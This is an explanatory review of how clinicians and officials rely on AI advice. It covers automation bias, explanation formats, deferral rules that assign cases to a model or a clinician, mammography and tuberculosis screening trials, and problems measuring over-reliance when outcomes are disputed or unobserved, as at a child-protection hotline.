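In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could see a diagnostic assistant's suggestions during the conversation. In the rest, the assistant ran unseen in the background and the doctor had no reference material. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions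 and 62.3% of those without. Their first choice was correct in 57% and 47.8% of consultations respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers also ran the assistant in the background for doctors who couldn't see its suggestions, to count how often doctors made its mistakes independently. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of diagnoses matched it among doctors who could see it, and 38.8% among those who couldn't. The second figure is high because the cases were deliberately difficult and led doctors and software to the same errors. Seeing the suggestion thus added 17 percentage points of matching errors. Dividing this by the largest possible increase, from 38.8% to 100%, suggests that about 28% of the doctors who would otherwise have avoided the error made it when they saw the wrong suggestion.

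That figure is very uncertain, since the 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The study was also too small to rule out much larger harm. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. A comparison with doctors who could look things up would probably have shown a smaller benefit.

An AI can also mislead people about a case by failing to flag it. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without an AI's marks. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They seem to have found unmarked images reassuring.

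### Clinicians who keep their own diagnosis

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) found that rejecting good advice was the more common problem. They pooled six of the seven clinical data sets in which Campagner and colleagues had looked for complementarity, covering more than 300 medical professionals. In every case, the clinicians made a diagnosis, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 6, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer.

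When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their own diagnosis 72% of the time. Their accuracy still rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1), though the paper's abstract gives the gain as 2 points.

Cabitza and colleagues found that when the clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, the odds of keeping the wrong diagnosis were about 2 to 1, which means the clinicians took roughly a third of the correct advice they needed. When the clinicians were right and the AI was wrong, the odds of switching to the wrong diagnosis were only about 0.2 to 1, which means they took less than a fifth of the wrong advice. So they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they were reluctant to switch in either case.

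Cabitza and colleagues call the rejection of good advice "disuse" and consider it the more serious barrier. They are judging the clinicians by the outcome. On the knee scans, the AI was only one point more accurate than the radiologists, so a radiologist who knew only the averages had almost nothing to gain by switching to the AI's diagnosis. She needed a way to tell which of its diagnoses were correct, but the AI provided only its answer.

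How often people switched also varied a lot between tasks. Radiologists switched in 13% of disagreements over knee scans and gained about 1 point of accuracy, while orthopaedic specialists switched in 44% of disagreements over spine X-rays and gained 9 points. But the X-ray study had only seven specialists, who each judged 12 images, so chance may account for much of the difference.

The same researchers propose a single score for appropriate reliance and would like developers and regulators to use it. The score is the share of all cases in which a person corrects a mistake or resists wrong advice, plus those in which the person and the model agree and the person's confidence moves in the right direction. The clinicians averaged 28%, which the researchers class as "poor". Their scale is too harsh to provide a useful pass mark. If his confidence never changed, the nurse would score 19%. Under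 the same condition, a nurse who chose correctly in all 30 disagreements would score only 30%, just enough for "fair".

Automation bias was large in the mammography experiment and small in these six studies, possibly because the set-ups differed. The mammography readers had reason to trust the product after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas the clinicians in the six studies always committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The effect may have little to do with machines in particular. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount.

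### Showing radiologists the reasoning

Seeing the reasoning behind advice might help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 radiologists in the United States each typed a diagnosis for the same 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A control group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument leading to one diagnosis (a "chain of thought").

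| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Share who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The step-by-step group also did 7.2 points better than the group that saw a single diagnosis (p = 0.04). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

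The last column gives little support for that conclusion. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step argument for a wrong diagnosis gave the same diagnosis about as often as those who saw a wrong diagnosis without one. The group shown step-by-step arguments also had a more accurate model to follow, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers. The difference between 75% and 80% is only one case out of 20, but if the whole group gets a case right because the model does, that case accounts for 5 percentage points of the group's accuracy.

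Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways. In a statistical model that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. Among cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step argument. They note that this second test also excludes cases in which the model's help mattered most. The experiment shows that asking for step-by-step reasoning can improve the final diagnosis, but it doesn't establish how much of the benefit comes from reading the reasoning.

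Radiologists did worst with the ranked list when its first diagnosis was wrong. Most of them gave that diagnosis even though the list included alternatives, perhaps because seeing it beside four weaker candidates made it more convincing. However, the formats were wrong about different cases, which makes them harder to compare. Nobody recorded what these radiologists would have answered alone, so they might have made some of the same mistakes anyway.

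### Explanations a person can check

Fok and Weld think most explanations fail because they describe how the AI reached its answer without showing whether the answer is right. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. Suppose an AI claims there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the claim or solve the maze themselves. If the AI highlights a route, the person can trace it and see whether it runs into a wall.

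They compare this with NP-complete problems, which probably take exponentially long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. If an AI searches for solutions and a person checks them, the two together can do better than either alone, even when the AI is less accurate than the person. The person accepts the routes that work and spends effort only on the remaining mazes.

Checking the highlighted route can confirm that the maze has a route, but not that it has none. If the highlighted route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the AI's "yes" may still be right because the maze may have another route. If the AI predicts that there is no route, it has nothing to highlight.

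Few of the tasks researchers study are like mazes. Highlighted words in a hotel review show what influenced the model, but they can't confirm that the review is fake. When the words match what the reader already suspected, they may only make a wrong answer more convincing. Highlighting a sentence works better for factual questions, where a passage from a trusted source can settle the answer. The nurse's difficulty is more basic, because no explanation on his screen can confirm that a patient will turn out to have needed urgent care.

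All 29 comparisons in the table fit the theory. People could use the explanations to check the answer in the five comparisons where explanations seemed to help, and in none of the other 24. Those five used mazes, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia and two sets of multiple-choice questions. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, knowing how the experiments had turned out. They count a written argument as checkable in some multiple-choice tasks and not in others, and someone who didn't know the results might have classified them differently.

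A person also doesn't need to check the answer to choose well between the two predictions. In the decision-theoretic framework of Guo and colleagues, a cue only has to reverse that choice, as learning about the paracetamol does without verifying any label. An explanation that drew the nurse's attention to the model's reliance on a normal temperature could therefore help him if it prompted him to ask about paracetamol.

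Ease of checking may also explain why AI has helped more in some parts of medicine than in others. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, software that marks possible adenomas on the screen raised the share of patients found to have one from 40.4% to 54.8%. The endoscopist can look at the marked spot immediately. A physician checking a language model's diagnosis of a complex case has to redo most of the diagnostic work. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis, since the trials differ in many other respects. The hypothesis would be worrying if true, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research finding that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

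### Deciding first

Some remedies change the timing of the AI's advice rather than its content. Buçinca and colleagues tested three, which they call cognitive forcing, and He and colleagues summarise the results. In one version people decided before they saw the AI's answer, in another they saw it only if they asked, and in the third they had to wait for it. All three are meant to make people think about the case themselves, and they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

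A remedy that reduces over-reliance may also make people reject more good advice. The clinicians in the six studies by Cabitza and colleagues all made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and they often refused correct advice. The studies had no comparison group that saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, so deciding first may not be the cause. In the reanalyses by Guo and colleagues and by Schoeffer and colleagues, people who answered first relied on the AI at closer to the ideal rate but were slightly worse at choosing which cases to rely on it for.

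Making people ask for the advice doesn't reliably protect them either. Physicians in the Pakistan trial saw ChatGPT's recommendations only if they chose to, and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores considerably. Waiting also has an obvious drawback in an emergency department.

Requiring the nurse to enter his own label first could help if he now copies the model's label without looking at the patient, and it would also give the hospital a record of his judgement. But if he already keeps his own label too often, the requirement could make him even less willing to switch.

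Teaching people where a model fails looks more promising than teaching them that it can fail. In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, a brief lesson explained that a model may perform differently on different data. The lesson reduced people's over-reliance on the model for cases unlike its training data. It gave them a reason to treat some cases differently from others, which a general warning would not.

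### A second opinion from other models

*Calibrating Reliance* treats the AI as a source of second opinions for the clinician. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial that added a further opinion, about the AI's advice itself. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

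Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation. The rating was the average from three language models of different families, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

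The test result gives physicians an estimate of the AI's overall reliability, while the coloured light varies by case and can help them see when to doubt the AI. Because everyone in the group received both, the trial can't show which one helped. The light is more likely to have done so, since only it could help physicians distinguish the three flawed recommendations from the three sound ones.

The errors may have been unusually easy for other models to catch because the researchers inserted them deliberately. If a case is misleading enough that ChatGPT gets it wrong on its own, the other three models may get it wrong too. The physician would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis and have more reason to accept it. A fairer test would use ChatGPT's own errors and report how often the light was green for them.

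## Clinical triage and rules that assign each case

If people often can't tell when to follow a model, a hospital could use a deferral rule, an algorithm that assigns each case to either the model or a clinician. The one assigned labels the patient without input from the other, so nobody has to weigh two conflicting predictions, and the clinician doesn't have to see every patient.

Such a rule can be more accurate than the better advisor alone only if each advisor is better on some cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for judging how scarred a liver is. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. Dividing the scans between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%. But the hospital doesn't know the stage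 when it assigns a scan, so a rule has to use information available then, such as the model's score.

### Comparing two expected losses

Let $x$ stand for everything known about a case before anyone assigns it, and $c$ for the cost of the clinician's time, in the same units as the loss. The optimal rule sends the case to the clinician when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_H \mid x] + c < \mathbb{E}[\ell_{AI} \mid x].$$

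Suppose that, for a certain type of patient, the model is right 83% of the time and the clinician 88%. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and the clinician's time on a case as a loss of 0.03, the expected loss is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15 with the clinician and 0.17 with the model, so the clinician gets the case. If the clinician's time counted as 0.06, the clinician's expected loss would be 0.18 and the model would get the case.

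This rule makes the best choice the available information allows when the clinician's time counts as part of the loss, so no other rule that uses the same information can have a lower total loss.

### When a missed patient costs ten false alarms

The calculation changes if missing an urgent patient is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the model was 83% likely to be right because it gave the patient a 17% chance of being urgent and labelled her "not urgent". Of 100 such patients, 17 are urgent. Labelling them all "not urgent" misses all 17, which is as bad as 170 false alarms. Labelling them all "urgent" causes only 83 false alarms. The model should therefore switch to "urgent", although that label is wrong for most of these patients. With this weighting, "urgent" is the better label whenever the chance of urgency is above 1/11, or about 9%.

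The clinician is still right for 88 of the 100, but her 12 errors could be of either kind:

| Who labels the 100 patients | Right | Missed urgent | False alarms | Average cost, with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all "not urgent" | 83 | 17 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Model, all "urgent" | 17 | 0 | 83 | 0.83 |
| Clinician who tends to miss | 88 | 10 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Clinician who tends to over-call | 88 | 2 | 10 | 0.33 |

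The hospital should send these patients to the clinician who labels too many cases urgent rather than the one who tends to miss urgent cases, even though both are equally accurate. A rule that compared only accuracy could choose either clinician. The clinician who misses urgent cases might also improve if someone told her how much worse a missed patient is than a false alarm, since she may be labelling cases as though all errors were equally bad.

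Screening studies usually report two rates instead of a single measure of the harm from errors. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Giving the two rates equal weight implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. If 414 women in a group of 25,856 have cancer, one percentage point of sensitivity is about 4 women and one point of specificity is about 254. Weighting them equally therefore counts a missed cancer as about 61 times as bad as a false alarm.

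### When there are not enough clinicians

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, reports that screening programmes already lack radiologists and expect more work as guidelines extend screening to more age groups. A hospital in this position can't send every suitable case to a clinician. It should rank cases by expected benefit, which is the model's expected loss minus the clinician's.

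| Patient | Model right | Clinician right | Benefit of sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 57% | 2 points |
| B | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| C | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| D | 95% | 90% | −5 points |

If the clinician has time for two of these patients, she should see B and C, which prevents 0.25 errors on average. Seeing the two patients the model is least sure about, A and C, would prevent only 0.12, because patient A is difficult for everyone and the clinician can help little. If B took three times as long as C, she should see C first, because that prevents more errors per minute.

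An emergency department can't rank patients who haven't arrived yet, so it can use past days to find a cut-off that would have filled the clinician's time, such as sending her every patient with a benefit above 8 points. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of 0.08 to the expected loss of each case she takes. For the patient in the first example, the total would be 0.20 with the clinician and 0.17 with the model, so on a busy night the patient would stay with the model.

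A better rule can also reduce referrals. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, modified a deferral rule to account for how uncertain the diagnosis was. For detecting fluid around the lungs, this reduced the share of patients sent to experts from 69% to 36% with the same F1 score, which rewards both finding ill patients and avoiding false alarms.

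### From declining to answer to choosing who answers

Deferral rules grew out of the reject option that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. A classifier with this option can decline to answer for a fixed penalty, and it should do so whenever its probability of error exceeds that penalty. With a penalty of 0.15, it declines whenever its confidence is below 85%. But the penalty is the same whoever takes over the case. If the clinician were right for only 75% of patients like this one, sending her the case would have an expected loss of 0.28, and Chow's rule would still send it because the model's confidence is only 83%.

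In 2018, Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, which replaced the fixed penalty for handing over a case with one based on the errors of the person who would receive it. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train the model and the rule together by treating "ask the clinician" as one more label. A model that distinguishes colds, influenza and dengue would learn four scores, one for each disease and one for asking the clinician, and take the action with the highest score. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, credit Mozannar and Sontag with the first consistent method for more than two labels. A method is consistent if its decisions approach the optimal rule as training gets closer to its ideal result.

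With several clinicians, the optimal rule is still simple if it doesn't have to account for their time. For each case, it finds the clinician most likely to be right. The model answers if its best label is at least as likely to be right, and otherwise that clinician decides. Training the rule is harder. In the original method, every clinician who was right about a patient adds to that patient's weight. If six of eight were right, the patient counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Easy patients therefore get the most weight, and the model learns less from those where the choice matters. Rewarding only one correct clinician per patient avoids this but lowers the scores of the others who were right. A clinician who scores slightly higher early in training can then stay ahead permanently, and the rule may stop using a specialist who is valuable for a few rare cases.

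Montreuil and colleagues propose separately estimating how likely each label is and how likely each clinician is to be right, then comparing the estimates. In their tests, only this method remained stable as the number of experts grew, kept the rare specialists, and beat a model working alone on every real data set. Those data sets contained everyday images and types of forest, so the result is weak evidence about hospitals.

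A related paper lets the system buy information as well. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, have it choose an expert and, if worthwhile, a source of advice for that expert. The best pair has the lowest sum of expected loss, the expert's fee and the price of the advice. Suppose two clinicians each cost 0.03 and a blood test costs 0.04:

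| | Error without test | Total cost | Error with test | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Second clinician | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The hospital should order the test and send the patient to the second clinician, because the second clinician knows how to use the test, even though the first is better without it.

A system trained by multiplying a loss for the choice of clinician by a loss for the choice of advice can choose wrongly. In an example from the paper, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. One version of the multiplied loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of their two losses, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The system then picks the second expert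 because the first expert's high loss with advice raises their score, even though the best choice doesn't use advice.

Past records also rarely contain every test for every patient. Montreuil and colleagues therefore use one expert's unaided answer, which every record includes, as a reference. They estimate how often another option fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. For example, if the reference fails for 20% of patients, and the other option fails for 10% of the patients the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, that option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Records without the test still help to estimate how often the reference fails.

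### Choosing before the clinician has looked

A deferral rule assigns the case before the clinician has made a prediction, so it uses less information than someone who sees both answers. If there are only two possible labels and the rule already uses the model's label, adding the clinician's label would help little. The assignment affects the final label only when she disagrees with the model, and then she must have chosen the other label. The rule mainly lacks information about how sure she is and what she has noticed.

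Suppose she examines patients like the one in the first example and feels sure about half of them. She is right for 98% of that half and 78% of the other, while the model is right for 83% of each. The rule sends all these patients to her, so 88% get the right label. Someone who saw both answers and knew when she was sure could follow her for the first half and the model for the second, and 90.5% would get the right label. This would take no more of her time, since she examines all the patients anyway.

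The same limit applies to the nurse's question about paracetamol. The answer can't affect the assignment if he asks only after the patient reaches him. A hospital can collect some of this information at registration, but not a clinician's impression of a patient's colour or breathing. Assigning the case to one advisor also gives up any benefit from combining two opinions, as with the patient whose two separate risks of 8% combined to give 20%.

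### What the rule learns from

To train a rule, a hospital needs records that contain the model's output, the clinician's own answer and the correct diagnosis. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) collected such records in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* for CoDoC, a deferral system developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic AI without modifying it. It uses only the AI's confidence score for an image and learns the range of scores in which clinicians do better than the AI.

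Even a large data set can contain very few useful cases. The team fitted the rule for British breast screening to 12,169 cases, of which only 243 were cancers. For one American data set, they had 26 cancers.

With so few examples, many different rules fit equally well. Suppose the clinician was right and the AI wrong on two images with scores of 0.42 and 0.47, and the reverse was true at 0.30 and 0.60. A rule that sends her every image scoring between 0.31 and 0.59 gets all four right, and so does a rule that sends her only those between 0.41 and 0.48, but the first could send her far more new images. CoDoC handles this by smoothing, so that each record also counts as evidence about nearby scores. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing made almost no difference with large data sets but gave better results on new patients when the data set was small.

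A rule also depends on the clinicians whose answers it learned from. When the team tested CoDoC on British radiologists whose readings it had not used in training, sensitivity, specificity or both improved for every one of them, with average gains of 5.4 and 0.9 percentage points. But these radiologists came from the same screening programme, so the result is weaker evidence that the rule would work in a hospital that replaces its specialists with trainees, or whose clinicians get better or worse over time.

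An AI's scores can be misleading when it is used on a new group of patients. An AI developed elsewhere performed noticeably worse at an American screening centre. After the researchers refitted the deferral rule to local records, it raised sensitivity by 6.9 points over the centre's radiologists at similar specificity, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 13.2. They also report an improvement after fitting the rule to only 40 local cases. The rule was fitted to local data in both tests, so neither shows how it would perform if a hospital installed it unchanged.

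### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

The main British test used past mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom turned out to have breast cancer within 39 months. British programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a further opinion can settle disagreements. The researchers simulated sending cases either to the first reader alone or to the whole double-reading process.

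| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

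The last version did slightly better than double reading on both measures. Deferring to double reading also reduced readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. CoDoC was compared with both the AI alone and the clinicians alone, and therefore with the best fixed advisor.

Dvijotham and colleagues also say that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading, with only 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was higher but its sensitivity was lower, which in the test group meant about 100 fewer false alarms and 13 more missed cancers, though chance could account for some of the 13. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the additional missed cancers slightly outweigh the avoided false alarms. A programme would have to weigh that against saving about 50,000 readings.

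In the American data set with few cancers, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. The sensitivity figure is based on about 30 cancers. The data set counted a cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. A cancer that the radiologist overlooked would often emerge later than that and go uncounted, which makes the radiologists, and any rule that defers to them, look better than they are.

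For tuberculosis, the researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. All five systems were better than the radiologists. CoDoC still raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of them, but brought no significant gain for the two strongest.

To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the team fitted a rule with up to ten separate ranges of scores directly to the test data. Fitting to the test data gives the rule an unfair advantage, so its result is an upper limit for any rule that uses only the score. It approximates the best choice someone could make knowing only the score. The rule barely outperformed the AI alone. A hospital can run the same check before it installs anything. If the result is poor, radiologists may still have something to add, but the AI's score doesn't show in which cases.

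All of these results come from simulations that used old readings. In real use, radiologists would see selected images with an unusual share of cancers, and might read them differently once they knew how the images had been chosen.

### Assigning the X-ray or assisting the radiologist

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether it is better to give radiologists an AI's predictions or to divide the cases between the radiologists and the AI. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

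The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the statistical model that best fitted their answers, evidence from the AI that should have multiplied the odds of a disease by ten multiplied them by only about 1.8. The harm came from treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. If they had only underweighted the AI, it would still have improved their answers slightly.

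Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 50%, and the AI predicts 30%. The AI's prediction may be a reason to lower the 50%, because it is based on the same image that concerned the radiologist. A radiologist who overlooks this will treat the 30% as further evidence of the condition, because it is above 10%, and will raise the estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average, while an ideal reasoner would have given lower ones.

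Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI, an unassisted radiologist or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They counted the cost of the radiologists' time and treated the AI as free. Most cases were best handled by the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few by an assisted radiologist. If radiologists had used the predictions correctly, many more cases would have gone to assisted radiologists. The advice to have the AI and radiologists work separately therefore depends on radiologists misusing the predictions, which training might correct.

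The target in the assignment exercise is the best informed choice for someone who knows the AI's prediction, with assistance as an extra option. Comparing assisted with unassisted radiologists is an easier test than any of the three standards, because it leaves out the AI alone. The AI is a 2019 algorithm that reads only the image, and a system that could also use the clinical history might take over some cases that radiologists now handle better.

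Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports on a commentary that reaches a similar conclusion. In it, the cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, recommend dividing the work between AI and radiologists instead of having them compete for the same tasks.

### A randomised trial of 105,934 women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial in Sweden, which tested a more cautious kind of assignment on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to screening in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 had one reader, and those scored 10 had two. The AI also helped the radiologists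 detect cancers.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the top of the interval is just inside their limit. This is good evidence against a large rise in missed cancers but doesn't establish a fall. Sánchez reports that the number of readings fell by 44%.

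Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found more cancers. The AI group had about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 6.8, although random assignment should have made the true numbers almost equal. Part of the difference is probably due to cancers in the control group that haven't been found yet. Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group may never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

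MASAI compared the new arrangement only with double reading. The AI didn't decide alone in any group, so the trial doesn't show whether the arrangement beat the best fixed advisor, let alone the best informed choice or the choice in hindsight. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the assignment, because the radiologists saw the AI's findings too. But the comparison is the relevant one for a screening programme that would otherwise keep double reading, and a large randomised trial is much stronger evidence than a simulation.

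Updating the AI could change the results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. A programme that kept the same cut-off after the update would send different women to a second reader. With either version, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader.

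### What happens to the clinician's skill

All these calculations treat the clinician's accuracy as fixed, but it may change once the AI takes over the cases it handles better. The main evidence is the study of Polish endoscopists, whose unassisted detection of adenomas fell by about a fifth after they began using AI. Sánchez concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are. The endoscopists also worked with an AI that marked the screen, whereas clinicians under a deferral rule would read fewer cases, but unaided. That could preserve their skill better, or it could leave them with too few ordinary cases to recognise an unusual one.

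Even a modest decline in the clinician's accuracy would affect the assignment. If she fell from 88% to 84% in the first example, the expected loss from sending her the patient would be 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19, compared with 0.17 for the model, so the model should keep the case. A rule fitted to old records would still send it to her. If the hospital updated the rule, she would see fewer such patients and might lose more of her skill, and the next update would then assign her even fewer. Each update would be correct by the rule's calculation, but the hospital could end up with nobody able to take over when the model fails.

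Once the model handles a type of patient alone, new records no longer show how clinicians would have labelled those patients, so the hospital cannot compare clinicians with the model on them. Sending clinicians a small random share of these cases would provide those records and give clinicians some practice. If the model is 5 percentage points more accurate on these patients and clinicians label 4% of them, overall accuracy on them falls by 0.2 points. The hospital could avoid this loss by acting on the model's label in every such case and only recording the clinician's.

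## Administrative review when the right answer is disputed or unobserved

Public officials make many decisions that nobody can check later, whereas a hospital can often find out whether a patient needed urgent care. When someone phones a child-protection hotline about a family, a screener has to decide quickly whether the county should investigate. The county may never learn whether the child was in danger if nobody visits, and a visit may itself remove the danger. Even people who know all the facts may disagree about whether a home is neglectful.

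The county can judge whether a model's prediction was better than a screener's only if both were trying to predict the same outcome and the county knows that outcome for every family, including what would have happened without its intervention. Child-protection records rarely include this information, and the gaps can make a good override look like a mistake or a bad one look correct.

### Two hundred disagreements at a hotline

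In an invented example, a county's model predicts whether a child will be in foster care within two years and labels each family high or low risk. The screener disagrees with the model about 200 families with one child each, and follows her own judgement every time. She sends an investigator to the 100 that the model labelled low risk and closes the cases of the 100 it labelled high risk.

In the investigated families, 40 children would have come to serious harm if nobody had visited. The visits lead to help that protects 25 of them. The other 15 come to harm anyway, and the county places 10 of those in foster care. Its records show 10 placements and 90 children who stayed at home. Grading her by foster care placement would count 90 of her 100 overrides as under-reliance, although 40 of the 100 were correct. The 30 correct overrides counted as errors include 25 in which her decision prevented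 the harm and 5 in which the child came to harm but never entered foster care, which is only a proxy for harm.

Forty-five children in the families she turned away are harmed at home. No investigator sees them, so the county places none of them outside the home, and in its records she appears to have been right all 100 times. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. In practice, later calls would bring some of these children to the county's attention.

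| | Screener right, by the records | Screener right, in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated despite a low-risk label | 10 | 40 |
| Not investigated despite a high-risk label | 100 | 55 |
| Total out of 200 | 110 | 95 |

The model was right more often, by 105 to 95, but in the records she beats it by 110 to 90. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct this error. Strategy grading would not correct it either, because the county would have to estimate each advisor's expected performance from the same records.

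### When an override looks like under-reliance

In *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) call these problems outcome measurement error. They point out that most laboratory studies of reliance avoid them by using tasks, such as predicting house prices or identifying types of forest, where past human decisions did not shape the recorded answer. A measure of reliance that works well in such a study may fail in a public office.

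In one of their examples, a model that predicts re-arrest often labels young defendants high risk because young people are more likely to be re-arrested. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they consider young people less culpable. An evaluator who counts re-arrests will record many of these releases as under-reliance, even if the judges understood the risk. Guerdan and colleagues worry that managers will then press officials to follow a model that predicts the wrong thing.

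Agreement between a judge and a model can be misleading too. If the police arrest someone without good reason, a judge and a model that both expected an arrest will look right, even though the defendant did nothing wrong.

The records also affect what the model learns. If past visits protected children in a certain type of family, few of those children will have entered foster care. A model trained on these records will underestimate the danger such children would face without a visit. When a screener overrides the model's low score, she may be correcting this error.

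She may also be wrong. An official could defend any bad override by saying that the model measures the wrong outcome, and Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need ways to tell justified overrides from mistaken ones. They suggest, among other things, checking predictions against outcomes that the model was not trained on.

### How much a visit would help

Even a perfect prediction of harm would not tell the county whom to visit. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, object that risk scores describe what will happen if nobody intervenes, while a good decision also depends on what will happen if somebody does. Suppose the county has time for one of these families:

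| | Risk of harm without a visit | Risk with a visit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Second family | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

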